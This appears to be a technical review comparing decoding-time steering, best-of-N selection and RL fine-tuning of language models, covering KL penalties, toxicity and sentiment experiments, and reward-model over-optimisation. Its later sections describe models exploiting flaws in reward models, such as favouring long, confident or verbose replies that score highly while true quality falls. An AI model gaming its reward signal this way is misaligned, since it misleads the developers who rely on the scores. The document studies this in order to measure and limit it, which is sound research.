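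Filtering real episodes avoids the problem if failed attempts do no harm. Someone who runs the base model ten times and keeps the best episode gets an average reward of 3.47, more than any single attempt can average, because the good luck in the kept episode really happened. In an early example, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, and their best model combined imitation of human demonstrations with rejection sampling. So RL isn't automatically the better choice for a task with outside observations. But filtering can't undo what the model did in the discarded attempts, such as sending an email. And a model trained to copy the kept episodes would choose the forum 74% of the time and average only 1.26.

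When asked about models that use search engines or talk to people, Korbak replied that a policy is a set of distributions over actions, one for each state. Each would probably collapse onto the best action for its state, and he conceded that "arguably, that's what you want in RL." He thought the disagreement was mostly philosophical. Someone who wants a decision-maker may see language training as a means to that end, while someone who wants a source of knowledge may value closeness to human text for its own sake.

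The reply is correct as a description, but it leaves out how to choose the distribution for each state. Choosing it requires forecasting the eventual reward, averaged over what the tools or people might do next. FUDGE's prefix scorer makes a similar forecast for text, but it averages only over the model's own continuations. RL theory is largely about estimating and using such forecasts when the outcome also depends on something outside the model.

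When a model acts in the world, there are also doubts about what the KL penalty measures. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that a model will generally avoid a drastic strategy, such as blowing up a building to get someone out of it quickly, unless similar strategies have succeeded before. It adds that people want to limit changes in outcomes, whereas the penalty limits changes in actions. For a fixed environment, the KL divergence between outcomes can't exceed the divergence between actions. A penalty on actions is therefore stricter than one on outcomes, and it penalizes a model for rewording an email even if nothing else changes. But neither penalty accounts for how bad an outcome is, so raising the chance of deleting the wrong file from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.014 to the divergence.

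### RL without the penalty

Lambert reports that developers training reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty so that the models would learn more. In his example, a GRPO run on OLMo 2 7B with β = 0, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which he considers healthy. Checks on mathematics answers and code are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so there is less need for the penalty as protection against a flawed score. He notes that the equivalence with a conditioned target holds only with the penalty on.

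This supports the readers who called the penalty a practical device, but it doesn't rule out a connection with conditioning. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that even without an explicit penalty, RL tends to find the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model in KL divergence. For a pass-or-fail reward, the closest model that always passes is the original model conditioned on passing. If RL always found that closest model, it would produce exact conditioning without a penalty.

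The toy model shows why it generally won't. Suppose "Oh no" earns a reward of 0 and the other three replies earn 1. Each complete reply has its own adjustable logit, and training follows the gradient of average reward until that average reaches 0.99.

| Reply | Base model | Conditioned on passing | RL without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh lovely | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Oh no | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 |
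| Well now | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Well then | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.76 |

The model samples "Well now" more often than two equally good replies, so training reinforces it more often and its lead grows. Removing the bad reply lowers entropy from 1.28 to 1.01. The further drop to 0.76 doesn't change the reward, so a developer who cares only about passing has no reason to object to it, but one who wants to keep the original variety does.

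Entropy can also change when the reward contains no information. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards between 0 and 1. Conditioning on such rewards should leave a model unchanged, since every text has the same expected reward. But training on a broad mixture of prompts raised entropy and made the models less capable. Training on a narrow set of math prompts could improve math performance if the model already gave the right answers high probability. The choice of target doesn't explain these changes, which came from the training process.

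RL has done well in some comparisons with supervised training, a method that Korbak and colleagues had counted as a success for minimising divergence without RL. Lambert describes a visual navigation test by Chu and colleagues in which models learned directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". RL raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. It isn't clear that reward maximisation made the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues studied why RL makes models forget less of what they already knew and found that the whole advantage came from training on the model's own outputs, which methods that minimise divergence can also do.

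The newest systems for long tasks with tools have moved further from the Bayesian recipe. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty to speed up RL progress, and the training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For the TMax project, his own team trained models to work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapse during training less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero in the final recipe. Training was stable when episodes had fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable once they passed ten.

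Their main difficulty was that the model being updated drifted away from the version that generated the episodes. Long tasks make this worse, because training may continue while an episode is still running. The software that generates text can also calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. PPO's clipping uses the ratio of the two probabilities for each token, which can be misleading for rare tokens. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0003 triples the probability but hardly affects what the model writes, while a change from 0.5 to 0.7 matters much more but has a ratio of only 1.4. A 2026 method called DPPO therefore estimates the difference between the distributions more directly and ignores tokens for which it is too large.

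## Which controls attributes better: the head-to-head experiments

In a 2022 test, RL reduced toxicity much further than guided decoding did, with less apparent loss of fluency. In a 2024 experiment that used the same reward for both approaches, drawing several candidates and choosing among them worked better than RL. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the tests.

### The Quark toxicity test

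In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They tested it on 10,000 harmless prompts from a collection that tends to draw toxic text out of language models, generating 25 continuations for each prompt. Perspective, a Google service, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all the prompts. They used perplexity under GPT-2 XL as a proxy for fluency, where lower is better.

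| Method | Type | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Base model | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | Steering | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | Steering | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | Steering | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Further pre-training | Supervised training | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| PPO | RL | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
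| Quark | RL and conditioning | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

A continuation counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. In these results, PPO and Quark beat every steering method on toxicity while staying close to the base model's perplexity. Further pre-training, which continues ordinary next-token training on non-toxic web pages, did worse than the steering methods GeDi and DExperts, even though it also changes the model's weights.

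### How Quark works

Quark, the method that Lu and colleagues introduced, starts with a pool of continuations written by the base model and scored by Perspective. It then repeats three steps:

1. Sort the pool by score, split it into five equal groups, and give each group its own label, a new token that goes in front of the prompt.
2. Train the model to predict each continuation from its label and prompt. A penalty on KL(base ‖ model) keeps the model close to where it started.
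3. Generate new continuations with the label of the least toxic group in front of the prompt, score them, and add them to the pool.

After training, the developer always puts the best label in front of the prompt.

Lu and colleagues call Quark an RL algorithm because the model generates text, receives scores and improves its average score over many rounds. But each round is ordinary supervised training, and the finished model is conditioned on a label. If the pool held only the base model's own samples, the best label would mark those scoring in the top fifth, and a perfectly trained model given that label would reproduce the base model's distribution over those samples. Filtering the base model's outputs by a score threshold aims for the same distribution, but Quark does the sampling during training, so users don't have to wait for it.

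Lu and colleagues tested nearly this version. Average maximum toxicity on their validation prompts was 0.291 when new samples came only from the original model. It fell to 0.194 when they came from the updated model, because the top fifth of the pool kept getting less toxic. Conditioning once therefore produced a large part of the improvement, and repeating it with fresh samples produced the rest.

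The labels for the worse groups also matter. Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the small set of top-scoring texts. This looks like the distribution collapse Korbak and colleagues warn about. Training on the whole pool, with bad examples labelled as bad, largely prevented it.

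### The judge was also the teacher

PPO and Quark used Perspective's scores as their reward, and Perspective was also used to grade all the methods. Lu and colleagues ran PPO and Quark and took the other methods' toxicity scores from the DExperts paper. For that paper, Liu and colleagues had trained the expert and anti-expert on public comments labelled by people, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. For GeDi, they used a toxicity model its developers had released, and they retrained PPLM's classifier on the data from the original PPLM paper. PPO and Quark could therefore learn to match Perspective's scores even where those differ from human labels, which the steering methods could not do.

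Access to Perspective, the judge, doesn't fully explain the results, because Liu and colleagues also used it to choose the documents for further pre-training. They kept the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents, and toxicity fell only to 0.428. PPO and Quark also had the advantage of learning from scores on the model's own continuations, and they were trained on 85,000 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

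Quark and PPO kept their lead on story-writing prompts from a different source than their training prompts. Average maximum toxicity was 0.193 for Quark, 0.234 for PPO, 0.261 for GeDi and 0.343 for DExperts. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was almost as low for GeDi (5.0%) as for PPO (4.8%), but GeDi's perplexity was high, at 91.

The experiments leave out a filter that uses Perspective. If a developer can call the service during training, they may also be able to call it during generation and redraw any continuation that scores 0.5 or more. This filter would reduce the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 0%, because it applies the same test used to evaluate the results. For 48% of the prompts, the base model's 25 continuations would all have passed without a redraw. The 0% would be little evidence that people found the text less toxic, and the same doubt applies,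 less strongly, to the results for PPO and Quark.

The sentiment test is a useful check because the classifier that graded the results had more in common with DExperts' training data. PPO and Quark again trained on the grading classifier, but this classifier and DExperts' expert and anti-expert had all learned from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film reviews. The table shows how often each method produced the requested sentiment.

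| Method | Positive text from negative prompts | Positive text from neutral prompts | Negative text from positive prompts | Negative text from neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| PPLM | 8.7% | 52.7% | 10.3% | 61.0% |
| GeDi | 26.8% | 86.0% | 60.4% | 91.3% |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 94.5% | 64.0% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 67.8% | 96.4% |
| Quark | 46.6% | 95.0% | 72.5% | 97.3% |

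On neutral prompts, DExperts and PPO perform about equally well. RL still leads on prompts that strongly favor the opposite of the target attribute, but by much less than it did for toxicity. This would be expected if some of RL's advantage in the toxicity test came from training with the same scorer used in the evaluation. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

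### The perplexity column

The apparent difference in fluency may also be due to a difference in measurement. Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.3 for GPT-2 Large on the toxicity test, while Liu and colleagues report 25.4 for the same model on the same prompts, but both papers give identical perplexities for the steering methods. Lu and colleagues seem to have measured the base model, PPO and Quark in a new way and compared the results with older measurements of everything else.

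A rough correction is to compare each method with the base model's perplexity from the same paper.

| Method | Rise in perplexity, toxicity test | Rise in perplexity, positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 27% | 57% |
| PPO | 26% | 33% |
| Quark | 10% | 27% |

The sentiment figure for DExperts uses the perplexity of 45.8 that Liu and colleagues report. The Quark paper lists it as 25.8, probably because of a copying error. With the correction, DExperts and PPO lose about the same amount of fluency in the toxicity test, whereas DExperts looks more than twice as bad in the published table. Ratios from two different measuring procedures may not be strictly comparable, but neither are the original numbers. RL still appears to do better on sentiment.

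Human ratings also suggest a smaller gap. Raters compared pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from a rival, for 100 of the toxicity prompts. The remaining pairs in each row were ties.

| Rival | Quark less toxic | Rival less toxic | Quark more fluent | Rival more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% | 7% | 26% | 19% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 29% | 15% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 26% | 21% |
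| Further pre-training | 12% | 12% | 23% | 18% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 28% | 18% |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the other methods, but these figures show ties with PPO and further pre-training. Quark's lead of four percentage points over DExperts, on 200 pairs, could easily be chance. The ratings also can't show that the methods are equally safe, because raters saw only two randomly chosen continuations per method for each prompt, most of them presumably harmless, while the automatic measure is based on the most toxic of 25. On sentiment, where every continuation is informative, raters preferred Quark to DExperts by 32% to 18% when the goal was positive text and by 37% to 29% when it was negative.

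### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Both methods should start from the same base model, use the same scoring function, and have access to the same practice prompts. Liu and colleagues did not need practice prompts, but someone training a prefix scorer could use them to generate its training texts. A judge that neither method has trained on should grade the results.

The comparison must also be at equal fluency or equal KL divergence from the base model. A single run of each method isn't enough, because every method can trade some fluency for more control. Liu and colleagues chose DExperts' strength after examining this trade-off, and Lu and colleagues chose Quark's KL penalty similarly. Running each method at several strengths and plotting the trade-off curves avoids comparing a weak setting of one with a strong setting of the other.

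Computation is harder to equalise, because training happens once while steering adds computation to every reply. Training a model with Quark to reduce toxicity took about 100 GPU-hours, after which the model ran once per token. DExperts runs three models for every token. An experiment should at least report the computation used for both training and generation. If the steering method draws several candidates, the trained model should get the same number of attempts.

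### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues at Google came much closer to these conditions in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024). Using PaLM 2-XXS, a small model, they tested their own steering method, best-of-N and three training methods with the same reward. They ran each method at several strengths and compared the results at equal KL divergence.

Their steering method uses a prefix scorer that estimates a value function, a quantity from RL. The value V(s) of an unfinished text s is the average reward of the finished text if the base model writes the rest. The probability of each candidate token t then becomes

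new probability ∝ P(t | s) × exp(λ × V(s, t)),

where V(s, t) is the value after adding t and λ sets the strength. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is the best possible trade-off at each step between raising the expected reward and moving the next-token distribution away from the base model. Controlled Decoding therefore solves an RL problem.

PPO solves a slightly different problem, because its KL penalty applies to whole replies. In the toy model with four replies, let the reward be the logarithm of the friendliness score and λ be 1. The value after "Oh" is 0.2 × log 0.9 + 0.8 × log 0.1 = −1.86, which multiplies the probability of "Oh" by 0.155. Conditioning multiplies it by 0.26, the average of the scores themselves. Taking logarithms before averaging makes an opening look worse if it sometimes leads to a very low score. "Oh lovely" ends up with probability 0.164, compared with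 0.237 under conditioning. The loss is small under the KL-regularised RL objective, since reward minus penalty is −0.99 here and −0.97 at the optimum.

Mudgal and colleagues trained the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE uses Yang and Klein's training method, with the finished text's reward in place of a label. Those rewards are noisy because the same opening can lead to very different endings. CD-Q trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The real reward is the target only for complete texts. For "Oh", for example, the target is the weighted average of the current predictions for "Oh lovely" and "Oh no", regardless of which one is in the training data. CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that the base model didn't generate.

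There are also two ways to use the scorer. Tokenwise control applies the formula above to every token. Blockwise control draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there. If each block is as long as the whole reply, blockwise control becomes best-of-N with N = K.

### Results at equal KL divergence

The training methods were PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant of DPO called IPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It has the same target distribution as KL-regularised RL. In these experiments, the model wrote both replies, and the one with the higher reward was treated as the better one.

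The first task was to write longer replies, chosen because length can be scored objectively. Best-of-N and blockwise CD-Q gave the longest replies for a given KL divergence, followed by tokenwise control and then the training methods. Blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates matched best-of-N with 50. The policy that KL-regularised RL aims for has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so PPO's shorter replies suggest that training had not reached that policy.

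The second task was to give more helpful and harmless replies. A reward model trained on human choices supplied the score, and PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, judged each method's replies against the base model's. Best-of-N had the highest win rates. Blockwise control came next, well ahead of PPO and IPO, but tokenwise control was barely better than the training methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N again came first, followed by blockwise CD-Q and then IPO.

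Best-of-N probably won the harder tasks because it scores finished replies with the reward model itself. On held-out human comparisons of complete replies, the reward model matched human preferences 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q's scorer. A scorer that is less accurate even on finished text is unlikely to score reliably at every token. Blockwise control uses the scorer for fewer decisions, and shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off.

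The KL comparison, if anything, put steering at a disadvantage. Mudgal and colleagues plotted only an upper bound on the divergence for best-of-N and blockwise control. They also measured divergence over whole replies, which the training methods optimise but tokenwise control does not. The judge came from the same family of models as the reward model, but this was true for every method.

Some of the gain in win rate may have come from longer replies. Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer, and when Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to stop this, the win rate fell. However, it may also have fallen because the penalty removed useful content.

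Methods with equal KL divergence can also differ greatly in computation, because a trained model writes one reply while best-of-50 writes fifty. Mudgal and colleagues addressed this on the length task by also drawing several replies from the DPO model and keeping the best. With 4, 8 or 16 candidates each, blockwise CD-Q still did better than DPO, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. They describe it as strictly better than DPO, but this result concerns only length. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both selection methods to a DPO model with four candidates and found them about equal.

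A prefix scorer may also work with a different base model, even though it learned to predict the original model's continuations. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q scorer with other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and blockwise control performed about as well as best-of-N.

### Comparisons on newer models

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) compared selection with training on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted a selection method that allows for cycles in people's preferences, where a majority prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single reward can represent such a cycle.

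Best-of-Nash draws 64 replies and uses a preference model to estimate the probability that each one would beat each of the others. It then finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of replies that no single reply in the set is predicted to beat more than half the time. Nash Mirror Descent finds an approximate solution faster through a series of small updates.

The main experiment used LLaMA3-SFT, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, with a preference model of the same size. For 100 prompts per dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each reply with the dataset's reference answer. Each pair was judged in both orders, and a reply won only if it was preferred both times. The table counts a draw as half a win.

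| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On summaries, both methods came close to a version of the same model trained with DPO. Hosseini and colleagues excluded HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback from this comparison because the DPO model had been trained on them, which they considered unfair. That left only the summary dataset, on which the DPO model had not been trained. The result therefore shows that selection can nearly match general preference training on an unfamiliar task. It doesn't show how selection compares with training for that specific task, which a developer choosing between the methods would normally do.

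Most of the improvement seems to come from the 64 candidates and a good preference model rather than the game theory. A simpler rule, which picks the reply with the highest average chance of beating the others, reached 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7% on the three datasets. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 replies that Hosseini and colleagues examined, one reply beat every other, so the equilibrium chose that reply too.

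Another experiment compared selection and training under more closely matched conditions, using Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Both methods used the same 8-billion-parameter preference model. The trained version used Nash-MD, an RL-style method that also aims at a Nash equilibrium, for one pass through HelpSteer2.

| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win rate with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
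| Base model | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Nash-MD training | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 52.0% |

Training mostly turned losses into draws, while selection more than doubled outright wins. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two of these win rates is about 5 percentage points, so a lead of 9 or 10.5 points is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence. Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model size and training budget.

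Selection also used far more computation for each final reply. It required 64 candidate replies and 2,016 pairwise comparisons by a model more than ten times the size of the one writing, whereas the trained model wrote a single reply. The experiment did not include a version in which the trained model also chose among 64 of its own replies.

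## What happens when the score being optimised is wrong

A reward model trained on human choices will overrate some replies. Any method that favours high scores also favours those replies, and the more strongly it optimises the score, the more of them it produces. Over-optimisation begins when true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising.

Suppose 30% of a base model's replies are good and 70% are bad. A reward model correctly scores good replies 1 and most bad replies 0, but it scores some bad replies 2, perhaps because they are long and sound confident. These overrated replies make up 1% of all the base model's replies, so the reward model scores 99% of the base model's replies correctly. Best-of-N returns a good reply only if the N samples include at least one good reply and no overrated one, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

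| N | Good reply | Overrated reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 73% | 4% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 1.07 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 1.47 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 1.92 |

Quality peaks at ten draws. By then the batch almost certainly contains a good reply, so further draws mostly raise the chance of including an overrated one. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show the decline in quality. RL without a penalty has the same problem, since the overrated reply earns the highest reward.

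### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised instruction-tuned GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

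The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

RL: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, a sets how quickly quality improves and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The RL curve falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. They doubt that the RL formula holds very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

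Larger proxies gave better results, and b shrank smoothly as they grew. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, true quality keeps rising, half as fast as the score.

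The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Reward models may also share mistakes, and a reply that exploits a shared mistake would then count as an improvement.

### Why equal KL divergence isn't equal optimisation

RL moved much further from the base model than best-of-N, measured by KL divergence, both in improving the gold score and in over-optimising. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure for comparing methods, so this result does not show that RL is safer at a given distance from the base model.

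Best-of-N searches close to the base model, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises its KL divergence only from about 6 to about 10. Each RL step starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that increase may be unrelated to the reward. A model that learned to start every reply with a phrase the base model uses one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence of at least 4.6, even if its replies were no better or worse. A targeted change with a smaller KL divergence could alter the model's behaviour much more.

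The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score. RL needed a larger rise in the proxy score to get the same early improvement, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N did. So although best-of-N did better than PPO at equal KL divergence in the Controlled Decoding experiments, that didn't show it was less exposed to the reward model's errors.

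### Later tests of the curves

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The RL formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary RLHF runs, where training reward keeps rising while performance on other evaluations peaks and then declines, and models pick up habits that the reward model scores highly, such as verbosity or repeating rare tokens.

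Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one based on two limits. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a model with KL divergence K from the base model can gain at most σ√(2K). The amount of data sets the second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and even someone who knew which was best could expect a gain of only about σ√(2 log 2M). The achievable gain depends on the lower limit, so a developer should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

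The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. That experiment hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic rules, but the results for the larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly.

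Either way, more data brings diminishing returns. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The extra comparisons also came from new prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data. For RL, Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal KL-regularised model by reweighting 8,192 sampled replies per prompt, so their results leave out any errors that real training would add.

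Their theory predicts that true quality levels off rather than falling. In the proof, each reply's score is its expected true quality given all the comparisons, so choosing a reply with a higher score never lowers expected quality. This is not guaranteed with a trained reward model, so optimising too hard against one can reduce true quality as well as waste effort.

### What limits best-of-N

Huang and colleagues ask how far best-of-N can fall short of a better model when the score is imperfect. Their answer depends on two quantities, measured for a single prompt:

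- The reward error, ε, is the typical size of the score's mistakes on the base model's replies. It is the square root of the average squared error, which is 0.2 in the example with overrated replies.
- Coverage, C, describes how well the base model's replies cover those of the better model. It is the average, over the better model's replies, of how many times more likely the better model makes them. A model that gave only the good replies, in their original proportions, would make each 1/0.3 times as likely, so C would be 3.3. A low number means good coverage.

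No selection method can guarantee a shortfall in true reward much smaller than √C × ε. For best-of-N, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, the guarantee is

shortfall ≤ C/N + √N × ε.

The C/N part shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a reply as good as the better model's. The other part grows because best-of-N can make any reply up to N times as likely as the base model does. If it favours replies with large scoring errors, the average squared error can grow N times, and the typical error √N times. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

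A developer who knew C and ε could choose N to balance the two parts. The bound on the shortfall would then shrink in proportion to ε^(2/3), so a thousandfold cut in the reward model's errors would reduce the bound only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better than this in general. When answers are simply right or wrong, though, best-of-N with a well-chosen N can come close to the limit for any method.

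Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has separate settings for caution and computation. It draws N replies and calculates a cutoff from their scores. Replies below the cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it. Rejection sampling then picks a reply according to these weights. The resulting distribution maximises reward minus a penalty on χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare replies much more heavily than KL divergence does. A reply's weight grows linearly with its score above the cutoff, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty, so one greatly overrated reply has less influence.

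Drawing more replies only brings the output closer to this fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. With the right level of caution, it matches the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. But finding that level requires knowing C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for each of four reward models.

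| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best caution setting but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

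### A different verdict under win rates

Block, who helped develop that theory, later revisited the question using a different measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) changes three assumptions and proves that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
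|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Chance of beating a reply from the base model |
| Reward model's error | Average squared error | Share of pairs it ranks wrongly, with mistaken ties counting half |
| Distance of the better model from the base model | Average ratio of their probabilities | How much of the better model's probability lies beyond a fixed multiple of the base model's |

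Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions suit reward models better, because reward models learn from comparisons and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. For example, doubling every score changes the squared error but not the reply that best-of-N picks.

The two results reach different conclusions mostly because they measure success differently, so they don't contradict each other. The earlier proof relied on rare replies with very high true reward. Missing these replies can greatly lower the average reward but hardly affects the win rate, because a reply that is a thousand times better still counts as only one win. Win rate has a weakness as a measure of safety, because a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one both count as a single loss.

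Best-of-N can still over-optimise under the new assumptions, because the part of the bound due to ranking errors grows in proportion to N. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N replies and returning one at random from the top 1/M, where M is a fixed number. With M = 10 and 1,000 draws, the method picks at random from the 100 highest scorers. In the example with overrated replies, about 90 of those 100 would be good, while the single highest scorer would almost certainly be overrated. As N grows, the method approaches sampling from the base model and keeping only replies that score above a fixed threshold. A developer must still choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more popular where there is no need to protect against a large N.

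### Choosing N from real outcomes

The score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so a developer needs evidence of true quality to choose N. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on GSM8K, using 512 stored replies to each of 1,319 test questions. With OASST as the reward model, the average score of the chosen reply rose with N for all three language models tested, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

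Their method uses a log containing one reply per prompt and its real outcome, such as whether the answer was correct, to estimate how well each N would work. Best-of-N multiplies a reply's probability by a factor that depends only on its rank. If there are no ties and u is the share of the base model's replies that score lower, the factor is about N × u^(N−1). For N = 8, a logged reply that outscores 90% of others therefore counts 3.8 times, and one that outscores half counts 0.06 times. The developer can estimate u by sampling and scoring more replies to the same prompt, without access to the model's probabilities.

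When N is large, reweighting alone gives noisy estimates because few logged replies rank high enough to get much weight. Schweisthal and colleagues also use a model to predict the outcome of the reply that best-of-N would choose, then correct its predictions with the reweighted log. In a synthetic test with N = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average. The correction reduced this bias to 0.003, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.455 wide.

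The developer can then choose the N with the highest estimated quality. A safer rule calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single draw and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single draw. With enough data, the chance that this rule makes average quality worse than the base model's stays below a level the developer sets, such as 5%. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST reward model, the safer rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate, and both rules did much better than always using N = 256. Both rules need logged outcomes from the task itself. These are easy to collect for maths problems with known answers, but much harder for qualities that only people can judge.

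### Remedies for sampling and for training

Stopping RL training earlier is much like choosing a smaller N in best-of-N sampling. Adding a KL penalty may not help much more. Gao and colleagues found that a larger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it affected true quality much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

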